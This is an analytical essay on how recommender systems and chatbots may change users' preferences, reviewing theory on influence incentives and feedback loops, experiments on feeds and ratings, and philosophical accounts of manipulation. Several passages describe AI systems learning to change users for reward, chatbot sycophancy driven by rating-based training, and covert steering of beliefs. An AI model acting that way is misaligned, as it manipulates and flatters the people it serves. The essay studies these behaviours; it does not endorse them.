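Many people would judge another case with the same numbers quite differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The best strategy under the real-time reward is the same as for Bob, but it gets Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of such a problem may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable. If they are right, finding an influence incentive doesn't show that acting on it would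 be manipulation.

### Why a long enough horizon makes influence pay

Bob's case follows a common pattern, in which the system takes a one-time loss for a lasting gain. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this pattern for problems with two cognitive states, a finite number of possibilities and no randomness, in which the user can't return to the first cognitive state after leaving it. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed user than it ever could from the unchanged one, then for any long enough horizon, every optimal strategy changes the user.

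If a system loses 1,000 points by changing a user's preferences, and then gains one extra point a day from the changed user, it breaks even after 1,000 days. A larger loss or a smaller daily gain only postpones that date.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem also concerns only the best possible strategy, which a real system with limited data may never find, especially if the gain takes years to show up. And the result covers welcome as well as unwelcome influence, since the changed user could be someone who has learned to love opera.

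### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Making every recommender myopic would help in some cases. A system with a horizon of one step can't carry out a five-step plan, and it won't trade immediate reward for a later gain that its objective doesn't include.

But a system with a short horizon also fails to account for the later harm its influence causes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait: a misleading headline gets a high score today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site's recommendations. As an invented example, suppose an honest article scores 5 every day, while clickbait scores 8 once and the reader's distrust then lowers the score of every later article to 1. A system that maximizes its score over one day will choose the clickbait, but one that maximizes its score over ten days will choose honest articles, which total 50, compared with 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 for starting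 with clickbait.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests of the idea succeeded. But a longer horizon may make other kinds of influence worthwhile. A system that plans over months would gain less from clickbait but might learn to form compulsive habits in users, so there may be no horizon that avoids both problems.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic in the first place. YouTube described a recommender in 2016 that chose each video by its expected effect on watch time. Carroll and colleagues describe this as optimising the watch time of a whole session, and they show how such a system can come to plan ahead without anyone programming it to:

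1. A model predicts how long the session will last if the system shows a given video now.
2. The system shows the video with the highest prediction.
3. Engineers collect the resulting sessions and retrain the model on them.
4. The new predictions take account of how the improved system will behave later in the session, so the next choice is better still.

Repeating these steps is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate predictions and stable users, it eventually arrives at the strategy a long-horizon planner would have chosen. Nobody knows how close real systems get to that strategy, because their predictions are noisy, their users also change for other reasons, and their feeds pass through filters and re-ranking. But the equivalence means that a system's horizon depends on the measure it predicts as well as how it chooses the next video.

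### Feedback loops and side effects

A recommender can also shift preferences when doing so doesn't help it meet its training objective. The definition of exploiting user tampering suggests a way to tell whether the system is exploiting a shift or merely causing it as a side effect. The shift is a side effect if the same training would have produced the same rule for choosing items in a world where recommendations can't change anyone's tastes. If the rule would have been different, the system was exploiting the shift.

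By this test, the reader's disillusionment with clickbait is a side effect, because the headline gets clicks whether or not she later loses trust. Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly, because side effects can be just as harmful. Their definition covers any case in which all the best strategies change the user relative to what would have happened without the system. This seems sensible for a regulator or a user, who mostly cares about the outcome. An engineer needs the narrower meaning, because removing the incentive to change users won't remove a side effect.

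The most studied side effect comes from *feedback loops*, in which users' choices train the recommender and its recommendations then shape their next choices. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) models a user's interest in an item as a number that can be positive or negative. In a typical case, her interest rises by a small amount each time she clicks on the item and falls by the same amount each time she sees it without clicking. The higher her interest, the more likely she is to click.

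When her interest is 0, she clicks half the time, so the rises and falls cancel out on average. When it is 1, she clicks about 73% of the time. If each response moves her interest by 0.01, the next hundred showings will raise it by roughly 0.46, which makes further clicks more likely. At −1 the same thing happens in the other direction, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to become strong ones.

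Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a user's interest in an item will eventually go to an extreme if the system keeps showing it to her forever. The recommender affects only how fast this happens. In their simulations, a system that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed her the five items she liked most pushed her interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn her interests by trial and error. Random recommendations also pushed her interests to extremes, but more slowly than the other systems. Better predictions can therefore speed up the drift, even if the system optimizes only for the next click.

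Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items, so that the system never has to show any one of them indefinitely. The analysis applies to real people only if exposure reinforces their interest in this way, and some people get bored instead. They also cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated feedback loops using real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. At each step, a simulated user either takes an item from the recommender's list or chooses independently, and the recommender periodically retrains on these choices. The *adoption rate* is the share of choices taken from the list.

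Earlier studies disagreed about whether recommenders widen or narrow what each person consumes. Barlacchi and colleagues found that both answers can come from the same simulation. Comparing users at the end of a run can make those who followed more recommendations appear to have consumed a wider variety of things. But when the adoption rate is held fixed, the variety that the same users consume falls over time under every recommender tested.

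This is evidence about consumption, which can narrow without any change of taste, as it might have in Nadia's case. Some of the narrowing could also come from how the simulation represents people. When simulated users choose independently, 40% of the items they consider come from their own past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular. That may be realistic, but it makes it unclear how much of the narrowing is due to the recommender.

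### What is known about systems in use

The conditions for an influence incentive exist outside simulations. Besides YouTube's work on longer horizons, Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on training the recommender of a very large short-video service to improve retention. TikTok's focus on retention and Instagram's ranking of whole sequences also suggest that these conditions exist, but none of this shows how far ahead a platform's system plans or whether its users' tastes have changed as a result. A 4% rise in retention could come from better recommendations or from users becoming easier to retain.

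Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still an open empirical question whether real long-horizon recommenders learn harmful strategies of this kind. Outsiders would struggle to answer it from published code or company announcements. They would need to know what the system maximises and over what period, and then compare users who received its recommendations with similar users who didn't.

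Chat assistants raise a similar question, because developers train many of them on people's ratings of their answers. People rate an answer after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of inconvenient information can raise its rating. Carroll and colleagues say that documented *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, is consistent with this incentive. They also cite a 2023 paper on chatbots rewarded for engagement with millions of users, the same objective that causes concern in feeds.

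Sycophancy, however, is closer to clickbait than to what happened to Bob. A flattering answer can win approval immediately without changing what the user will want later. To show the kind of influence Bob experienced, researchers would have to find an assistant that gives up some approval early in a conversation and regains it later from a user whose preferences have changed. They would also have to check that the behaviour disappears when training no longer rewards the later approval.

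## Telling learning apart from a change of taste

A change in someone's behaviour is not enough to show that a feed changed her tastes. Suppose Nadia watches more true crime than she did six months ago. She may have a higher opinion of it, she may care more about what it offers, or the service may show her little else. In a simulation, the programmer knows which of these happened because they wrote the rule behind the change. With real people, researchers need an experiment that varies one of these factors and holds the others fixed.

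### Two ways from 0.1 to 0.3

*Learning* is a change in a person's beliefs about items while her underlying taste stays the same. The new belief may be false, so the customer who came to trust the flashy language course was learning in this sense. A *taste change* is a change in how much a person values something while her beliefs about it stay the same.

A simple formula keeps the two apart:

expected enjoyment = taste weight × believed quality

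Believed quality is how good Nadia thinks a typical crime documentary is, from 0 to 1. Taste weight is how much enjoyment she gets from each unit of quality. Her expected enjoyment can triple in two ways:

| | Taste weight | Believed quality | Expected enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia in January | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Nadia in June, if she has learned | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Nadia in June, if her taste has changed | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

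Suppose she expects 0.2 from a cooking video and always picks whatever she expects to enjoy most. She picks the cooking video in January and the crime documentary in June, whichever of the two changes took place. If the change is even across the genre, more clicks won't show which one it was, because tripling the believed quality of every crime documentary has the same effect on her choices as tripling her taste weight.

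Real learning is rarely that even, which gives an observer some hints. If Nadia's interest has grown only for the two series she has sampled, she has probably learned something about those series. If it has grown for every crime documentary, including ones she knew well and used to find dull, a change of taste looks more likely. But these are guesses about how learning usually goes, and the clicks don't confirm them.

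The two explanations come apart once her belief about a particular film is fixed. Suppose Nadia watches the same documentary to the end in January and again in June, and both times she judges its quality to be 0.4. If she has only learned about the genre, she enjoys the film as much as before, at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If her taste has changed, she now gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from it. (She also knows the ending by June, so a real test would need a comparison group that had watched it twice without the feed in between.)

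Another test is whether she would have started watching in January if someone had convinced her then that the typical crime documentary was worth 0.6. If so, all she lacked was the information.

### When only the menu changes

The third possibility is that Nadia doesn't change. Suppose her choices are a little random, and her chance of picking a video is proportional to the enjoyment she expects from it. She expects 0.2 from each cooking video and 0.1 from each crime documentary.

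With ten of each on the screen, the crime documentaries have a combined weight of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the cooking videos 10 × 0.2 = 2, so she picks crime a third of the time. With eighteen crime documentaries and two cooking videos, the weights are 1.8 and 0.4, and she picks crime 82% of the time. If the menu had stayed even and her expected enjoyment of crime had tripled, she would have picked crime only 60% of the time. A change of menu can therefore affect what someone watches more than a large change in what she thinks or likes.

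The service knows what it showed her, so it can correct for the menu if it has the right model of how she chooses, or it can bring back the old menu for a few evenings. If she goes back to picking crime a third of the time, she hasn't changed. A researcher who has only her viewing history can't do either.

### What no record of behaviour can settle

A recommender system records the menus it shows a user, but not her wants or beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of what someone does is not enough to determine her preferences.

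They represent a person by two components. Her *reward function*, *R*, gives the value she places on each action in each situation. Her *planner*, *p*, turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The result is her *policy*, π, the full list of what she would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees π and wants to find *R*. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π regardless of what *R* is. Nadia's evenings of true crime, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

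- She wants crime documentaries and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid crime documentaries, and is so perverse that she always picks what she likes least.
- She doesn't want anything, and presses on crime documentaries anyway.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything she would ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the two absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. A realistic account of Nadia has to spell out wants and biases that together produce exactly what she does. The absurd accounts need only a list of what she does and a few extra lines, so they are among the shortest. And for any realistic account, putting a minus sign in front of both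 the wants and the planner gives another account of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account happened to be the shortest.

Software that acts on the wrong account could serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the software does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

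Their solution is to add what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's wants or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. One might be that people who complain about a film usually didn't enjoy it. People regularly judge each other to be irrational, and their judgments often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions.

Nadia's case is a small example of this problem. Her taste weight belongs to *R* and her believed quality belongs to *p*, but the service sees only the behaviour they produce together. Asking her doesn't completely get around the theorem, since her answer is also behaviour. But it requires only the fairly mild assumption that she knows roughly what she expects from a film and has no reason to lie about it.

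### Asking people what they expect

MovieLens is a good place to make that assumption. It is a free site, run by a university research group, that recommends films and collects ratings. It doesn't stream films or make money from them, so its users gain nothing by misleading it.

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment run there with 1,006 users. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted she would rate highest and divided them at random into three sets of 250. Films from the first set could appear both among the site's "top picks" and in a survey, films from the second only in the survey, and films from the third in neither. The survey showed a film's title and poster, and asked what rating the user expected to give it and how sure she was.

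The survey reminded users that some films existed without the site recommending them. By the stricter of two measures, users watched about 1.4% of the films that appeared only in the survey, compared with 1.2% of those that were neither in the survey nor in the set the site could recommend, and 3.2% of those in that set. So recommending a film did much more than remind users that it existed.

Aridor and colleagues argue that much of the difference comes from information. Users were more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it and if they felt sure about it. Recommendations also led people to look films up, raising the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%.

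The direct evidence that recommendations changed beliefs is weaker. On average, they had no detectable effect on how sure users were, or on how close users' expectations were to the site's predictions. There was an effect only among users who had been unsure about a film beforehand. Even for the least sure, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating only about a twentieth of a star closer to the site's prediction. This seems small compared with the change in the viewing rate, which more than doubled.

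Aridor and colleagues rightly point out that their test understates the effect, because users who were persuaded to watch a film no longer had an expectation to report. But a prominent place on the home page may also make people more likely to watch a film without changing their view of it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, still finds that information matters more than the reminder, particularly for less experienced users.

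A more basic limit is that an expected rating measures expected enjoyment, which is the product in Nadia's formula, not either factor. If she raises her expected rating for a crime documentary from two stars to four, she may have a higher opinion of it or a stronger taste for that kind of film. The question about how sure she is comes closer to measuring belief alone. The economists' model also assumes that each film suits each user to a fixed degree, which the user gradually discovers. This is reasonable for a study of information, but it means the experiment, which shows changes in choices and in some beliefs, could not have detected a change of taste.

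Still, most recommender data record only what people chose and how they rated it afterwards, not what they expected. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) sets out a procedure for collecting people's beliefs about films before they choose, which also lets researchers predict their beliefs about films the survey didn't cover. Researchers could also ask users to re-rate films they saw long ago. Users' beliefs about those films should have changed relatively little, so a steady rise in their ratings of old crime films would be some evidence of a new taste for crime films.

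### Changing only the predicted rating

Another approach is to show everyone the same programme and change only the predicted rating beside it. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied how a system's predictions affect people's preferences at the moment of consumption. The journal article *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports three laboratory experiments on the question. Two tested ratings of television programmes under various conditions, and the third examined how finely the effect varied within individual viewers.

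The system's rating acted as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. Viewers rated the programme higher when the displayed rating was inflated and lower when it was deflated, and the shift was roughly proportional to the distortion.

This could be a problem for any system that learns from ratings. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but the system displays 4.5, and she moves 30% of the way towards it and reports 3.45. The system's error then appears to be 1.05 stars instead of 1.5, and the system uses the inflated rating in its next prediction. Shmueli and Tafti worry about platforms that reduce their errors by moving people towards the prediction, and here that can happen without anyone intending it.

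The experiments clearly show that people's reports changed, but the cause is less clear. The viewers had just seen the programme and had little left to learn about it, so this design comes the closest of all these to a test of taste. But the effect depended on how reliable the system seemed. If people were merely drawn towards whatever number they saw, its source shouldn't matter, so they were probably treating the rating as evidence. A viewer who thought an episode was mediocre might decide that she had missed something if a trusted system predicted that she would love it, which would be a change of belief. She might also have enjoyed the episode more because she expected to, or have enjoyed it no more and simply adjusted her answer.

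Viewers in the programme-rating experiments answered right after watching, so the results don't show whether the shift lasted until the next day or affected what they watched next. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) later investigated whether other ways of displaying ratings could reduce the bias. A platform could adopt a better display without first determining whether the bias affects beliefs, enjoyment or only what viewers report.

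### Changing the feed

In the largest experiments, researchers change what people see on social media and then ask about their politics. Many of these experiments measure *affective polarisation*, meaning hostility towards the opposing party. Participants usually rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, built a browser extension that reordered X feeds as they loaded. The study, which *Science* published in 2025, had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, in the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model flagged posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After three days of unaltered feeds, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control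 groups kept their usual feeds.

A week later, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both differences are small on a 100-degree scale, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But they are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, and about three quarters of participants hadn't noticed that the extension affected their experience.

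Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the same election, 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either kept the normal ranking of their desktop feeds or received one of five alternatives, such as one that ranked compassionate posts higher and insulting ones lower, or one that added reliable news.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, this would move the average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use happens, so changing the whole feed might have a larger effect.

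Neither study shows a change of taste. An attitude can change in the same two ways as Nadia's expected enjoyment, and a thermometer question doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a Democrat feels two degrees warmer towards Republicans after a week with fewer insults. She may now believe that fewer Republicans are hostile, or she may believe the same things as before but mind the hostility less.

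Questions about knowledge might help to separate learning from a change of taste, and Stray and colleagues included some. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on how much participants knew about the news. Participants may still have learned something that changed their beliefs about their opponents' character. Those beliefs probably matter most here, and a news quiz doesn't measure them.

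In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse. They built a YouTube-like site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side.

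Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. According to Liu and colleagues, people picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points. So the change in viewing was no larger than the change in the videos on offer would have produced by itself.

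Political attitudes hardly moved. The main exceptions were two shifts towards more conservative views in one experiment, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment gave people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't. Yet almost 90% of its participants said they had learned something new. Perhaps what they learned was irrelevant to their opinion or supported both sides.

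These sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of use. Liu and colleagues note that much shorter videos have changed attitudes in other experiments, and their own participants' attitudes shifted slightly depending on which side the first video took. The slanted algorithm seems to have had less effect than that single video, which participants didn't choose.

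### Why turning an algorithm off may change nothing

Some of the best-known null results come from experiments that researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, and in related experiments they reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, as Stray and colleagues recount.

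In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

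Turning it on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Turning it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

The accounts people followed may explain this. Among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from an account someone follows keep appearing after she turns the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues calculated what people's chronological feeds would contain after the experiment, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts for those who had tried the algorithm.

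This is a lasting change, but much of it may be in what users are shown. A user who followed five activists in July will see their posts in September even if her opinions have returned to what they were. Her list of followed accounts is partly her own choice, so it may also reflect a new interest. To separate the two, researchers could remove the accounts that users added to their lists during the experiment and see whether users follow them again.

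The effects of turning the algorithm on and off may also differ simply because people who had actively chosen the chronological feed over the default respond to an algorithm differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but acknowledge that they can't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control.

### Whether the effects last

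An effect that disappears as soon as the feed returns to normal may have been a mood. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, while scrolling, but showed no significant difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment. The change in their warmth towards the other party was still present a day after the experiment ended.

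That one day is the longest gap between treatment and measurement in any of these experiments:

| Experiment | What changed | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Choices, and the beliefs of users who had been unsure | During the six months |
| *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* | Reported ratings | Immediately after viewing, in the experiments on programme ratings |
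| Liu and colleagues | Choices, and attitudes very slightly | Immediately after viewing |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Attitudes towards the other party | One day after the experiment |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Political opinions, and choices of whom to follow | At the end of the seven weeks, before people left their assigned feed |
| Stray and colleagues | Attitudes, and time spent on each platform | While the altered feeds were still running |

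Stray and colleagues describe the effects they found as sustainable, because a platform could run a new algorithm indefinitely and users tend to adjust to such changes within about three months. This is a reasonable point about policy, but it doesn't show what would happen to the same people if the platform restored its old ranking.

A lasting effect wouldn't show that people's tastes had changed, because beliefs can last as long as tastes do. To test for a change in taste, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two feeds for several months, return everyone to the same feed, and wait a few weeks. Both groups would then watch the same unfamiliar documentary to the end and report how good they thought it was and how much they enjoyed it. If the groups agreed about its quality but differed in how much they enjoyed it, the earlier feeds had probably changed their tastes.

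Such an experiment would be expensive, and Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough participants even for sessions of less than half an hour. Until someone runs one, the evidence shows that recommendations clearly change what people choose and sometimes slightly change their beliefs and attitudes, but whether they change tastes remains unknown. The lack of evidence for a change of taste is little reassurance, since none of these experiments was designed to look for one.

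### When the distinction blurs

Even that experiment relies on a clear line between a belief about a film and a taste for it. Where the line falls depends partly on how much detail one uses to describe the film.

Suppose Nadia has always loved puzzles and gets one unit of enjoyment from each unit of puzzle-solving. In January she thought crime documentaries contained about 0.1 units each. By June she has found out that they contain 0.3, so her expected enjoyment has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. This is learning, because her love of puzzles hasn't changed.

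Suppose a researcher asks her only how well made she thinks these documentaries are, and she says 0.2 both times. To account for her new enthusiasm, the researcher has to raise her taste weight from 0.5 to 1.5, and so reports a change of taste. Both descriptions fit Nadia. In the extreme case, Stigler and Becker hold that tastes never change, and they can describe almost any new enthusiasm as a better way of getting something the person always wanted.

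A person may also have no settled taste. The anchoring experiments are based on the view that viewers construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recall one they already have. If Nadia has never thought about whether she likes documentaries about art forgery, a predicted rating of 4.5 stars may help create her opinion. It would be odd to call that learning, since there was no fact about her reaction to find out, and equally odd to call it a change of taste.

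Acquired tastes are perhaps the hardest case. Suppose a music service adds one jazz record a day to Ruth's playlist. In January the records sound like a blur of notes to her, but by June she looks forward to them.

Some of this is learning. She has found out which musicians she likes, and from each record she learns something about others like it. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film made people surer about similar ones. Someone who has seen *John Wick*, for example, has a better idea of what to expect from *The Equalizer*. Some of it may be familiarity, as when people get used to bitter coffee without learning anything new about it.

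But a large part of the change fits neither description well. Ruth can now hear the tune underneath the improvisation. She replays a record she heard in January and enjoys it far more. By the definition above, this looks like a taste change, because the record is the same and she had already heard all of it. Ruth would probably disagree and say that she is noticing things she missed, and that she has learned how good the record is.

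The earlier test was to ask what Nadia would have done in January if she had known what she knew in June. That test is hard to apply to Ruth. Someone could have told her in January that the saxophonist was playing variations on a familiar song, and she could have believed it, but she still wouldn't have heard them. She could only learn to hear them by listening to a lot of jazz, which is also what may have changed her taste.

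Her brother, who has never liked jazz, thinks six months of daily exposure just wore her down. A survey of Ruth's beliefs wouldn't settle their disagreement, because she and her brother could agree on every fact about the record that can be put into words. They disagree about whether to trust her judgement from January or her judgement now.

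## What makes an influence manipulative, in philosophy and in law

Ruth and her brother might both reconsider if they learned why the music service sent her so much jazz. Suppose the service pays lower royalties on jazz records and added them to her playlist for that reason, without telling her. She would love jazz as much as before, but many people would now suspect that the service had manipulated her. They would suspect this because of how her taste came about, whether she had learned something or acquired a new taste.

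Manipulation can also work through beliefs, without changing a person's tastes. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes someone who gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that their mother is coming to visit. The partner enjoys cleaning no more than before. The beliefs can also be true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which telling a person about real, recent plane crashes may be enough to keep them off a plane.

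Philosophers disagree about what makes such cases manipulative. Four cases, two of them new, bring out the differences:

- Owen's video app has a banner saying that it chooses each video to keep him watching for as long as possible. He has read the banner and believes it. Most nights he watches until one in the morning anyway, and regrets it.
- Marta is booking a hotel. The site recommends several that suit her, and it words the descriptions so that she is more likely to pick a sustainable one.
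- Ruth's music service sends her jazz because it is cheap and doesn't tell her so. She comes to love jazz.
- Sam tells a friend that he loved a detective novel, explains why, and warns her that the first hundred pages are slow.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports a real counterpart to Marta's case, in two randomised studies with 529 participants, one on hotels and one on instant coffee. Participants chose among products that matched their stated preferences, each with an explanation written by a language model. Plain information about sustainability left choices essentially unchanged. When the model framed the same information persuasively, 69% of choices were sustainable, and when it appealed to what other people choose, 67% were.

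### Influence that its target can't see

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

Some of these weaknesses, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, are common to almost everyone, while others are specific to one person at one moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that described the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "insecure", "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

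The emphasis on hiddenness comes from a view about what makes a decision someone's own. People are always under some influence, but they mostly don't feel manipulated, because they can notice an influence and allow for it. They can't allow for a hidden one, and when they discover it later, they feel played, which is different from the resentment of someone who gave in to a threat.

On this account, Sam did not manipulate anyone, and neither did Owen's app if Owen really understands what it is doing. Ruth's service counts as manipulative, even though she is glad about the result, because it concealed its reason and relied on her habit of letting the playlist run.

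Whether Marta's case counts as manipulation depends on the wording. Susser and colleagues don't regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels help people stop and think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, since this is meant to work without the customers noticing. By analogy, a plain statement of a hotel's energy use would be acceptable, while a line about what most guests choose might not be, because few guests would realise why the site had included it. In the experiment, the plain statement was the version that had no effect.

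A manipulative nudge could still be justified. Susser and colleagues say that calling a nudge manipulative identifies a harm, which a greater benefit may outweigh. Zard (2024) also treats wrongness as a separate question, asking in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* how far targeted advertising manipulates consumers and leaving how wrong that is for another work.

AI researchers still use the hidden-influence definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The study measures the effect as a shift in beliefs, so by this definition a chatbot could manipulate someone without changing their tastes.

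### Bypassing reflection

In his earlier work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he adds that a manipulator tricks people, and does so in a way that fails to respect their capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

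Owen's app starts the next video before he has decided whether to watch it, so it hardly engages his reflection and is fairly manipulative by the earlier definition. But nobody has tricked him. If manipulation also requires trickery, the banner may be enough for the app not to count as manipulative.

Ruth's service seems manipulative under either definition, because she couldn't reflect on a reason she didn't know about. The hotel site seems slightly manipulative, because it gives Marta information she can think about but uses words chosen to make thinking less necessary. Sunstein holds that most nudges are not manipulative.

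The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new and work by frightening them. These pictures bypass reflection about as much as many advertisements do, but they don't seem clearly manipulative, possibly because smokers ought to be frightened of smoking.

### Putting someone in a faulty state of mind

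The philosopher Robert Noggle's account explains the smoking case better. He compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator moves at least one lever away from its ideal setting. Fear of smoking is appropriate, so a picture that causes it isn't manipulative, but a picture that made people terrified of tap water would be.

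Noggle defines the ideal settings by the influencer's own view of them. If Sam sincerely praises the novel and it turns out to be dreadful, he has made a mistake but hasn't manipulated anyone. That result is sensible for people, but the standard is hard to apply to a recommendation algorithm, which has no view about what Owen ought to want. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, defines the ideal settings by what is actually in the target's interest. Her standard would work for algorithms, but someone would have to judge how much late-night video is good for Owen.

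If the answer is "less than he watches", the app has manipulated him despite the banner, because it has given him a stronger desire for videos than he has reason to have. Marta's hotel site doesn't manipulate her if its claims are true and she has good reason to care about sustainability.

Ruth's case is harder. Her new desire seems fine, since jazz is worth loving. But she may believe that the service picked those records because it expected her to enjoy them. If the service encouraged that belief, it gave her a false one. So the verdict depends on whether we judge her new desire or her belief about the service.

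One objection is that people can manipulate each other into better states of mind. Suppose Ruth's friends think she drinks too much, and secretly arrange for accurate articles about alcohol to keep appearing in her feed. Her beliefs become truer and her desires more sensible, but she would probably still feel manipulated if she found out.

### Manipulation in the open

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar deny that manipulation has to be hidden. On their view, undermining a person's ability to make choices that advance their own goals is manipulation if it is done to change what the person does. Preying on emotions, passing whims or cognitive biases would count. Many of these weaknesses affect people just as strongly when they know about them, and Owen's weakness is one of these. His goal is to be asleep by midnight, and the app keeps him from it every night even though it discloses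 exactly what it is doing.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that if Owen can't resist the next video, the app has coerced him, and if he can, it has merely offered him a bad reason that he chose to act on. Carroll and colleagues similarly classify an influence that someone knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and as coercion if they don't.

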